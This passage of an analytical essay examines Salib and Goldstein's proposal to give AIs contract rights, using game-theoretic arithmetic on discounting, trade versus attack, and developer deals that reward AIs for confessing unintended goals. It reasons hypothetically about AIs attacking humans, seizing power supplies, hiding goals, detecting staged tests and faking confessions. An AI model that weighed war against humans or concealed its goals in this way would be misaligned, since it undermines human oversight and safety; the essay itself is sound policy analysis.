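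Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would simply mean more trades were needed, but with steep enough discounting, even infinitely many trades can be too few. If each side values the next trade at 99% of the current one, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994 per trade. The argument therefore works only if trades are much more valuable than in the example or very frequent, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of trades.

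Trade also leaves mutual attack as an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI that expects humans to keep the peace with probability y can expect 6,000y from trading and 1,000 + 4,000y from attacking, so it trades only if y is above one half. Contract rights would still be a large improvement, because they would replace a game in which attacking is always better with one in which peace depends on trust, as in Goldstein's game of limited war.

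Humans must also still have something to sell, which Salib and Goldstein argue is possible even if AIs become better at everything. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its chips for work it valued more. But an AI that is short of energy has a reason to seize the power supply from the people using it. Trade could also shift the balance of power, because AIs would spend their earnings on computing power. For similar reasons, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve or copy themselves freely.

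There is some support for the idea that trade promotes peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites a review of research on states in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as linked it to conflict. The proposal would also have to suit the companies that build AIs, which might invest less if their AIs could keep what they earned. Salib discusses this in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

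### Deals with individual AIs

More modestly, developers could make deals with particular AIs before the law changes. For example, a developer could promise computing time, or a donation to a cause of the AI's choice, to any AI that admits to having goals its makers did not intend. The developer would learn about a danger early, and the AI would have an alternative to hiding or rebelling.

The main obstacle is again that the AI cannot rely on the promise. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI today cannot enforce a contract, and that its owner can take whatever the AI earns. The AI also loses its bargaining power as soon as it confesses. If it expected 0.24 from war and thought the developer had a 50% chance of keeping the promise, it would want a reward worth at least 0.48.

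The AI may also doubt that the offer is real, since developers stage artificial situations to test their models. If it believed that only one offer in ten was real, it would value a promised reward at a tenth of its full worth. A developer could reduce these doubts by paying part of the reward in advance, or by giving the money to an independent trustee with instructions to pay. It could also build a public record of honouring small deals, which would be worth the expense if later AIs learned of it and came forward.

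The developer would also need protection against false confessions. A well-behaved AI could invent bad goals to collect the reward, just as a weak state can claim to be strong, so the developer would have to check each confession. Deals are also less useful with an AI that expects to win a war easily, because few developers could offer it more than it could take by force. They seem most promising early on, while AIs have secrets that developers would reward them for revealing and little chance of winning a fight.
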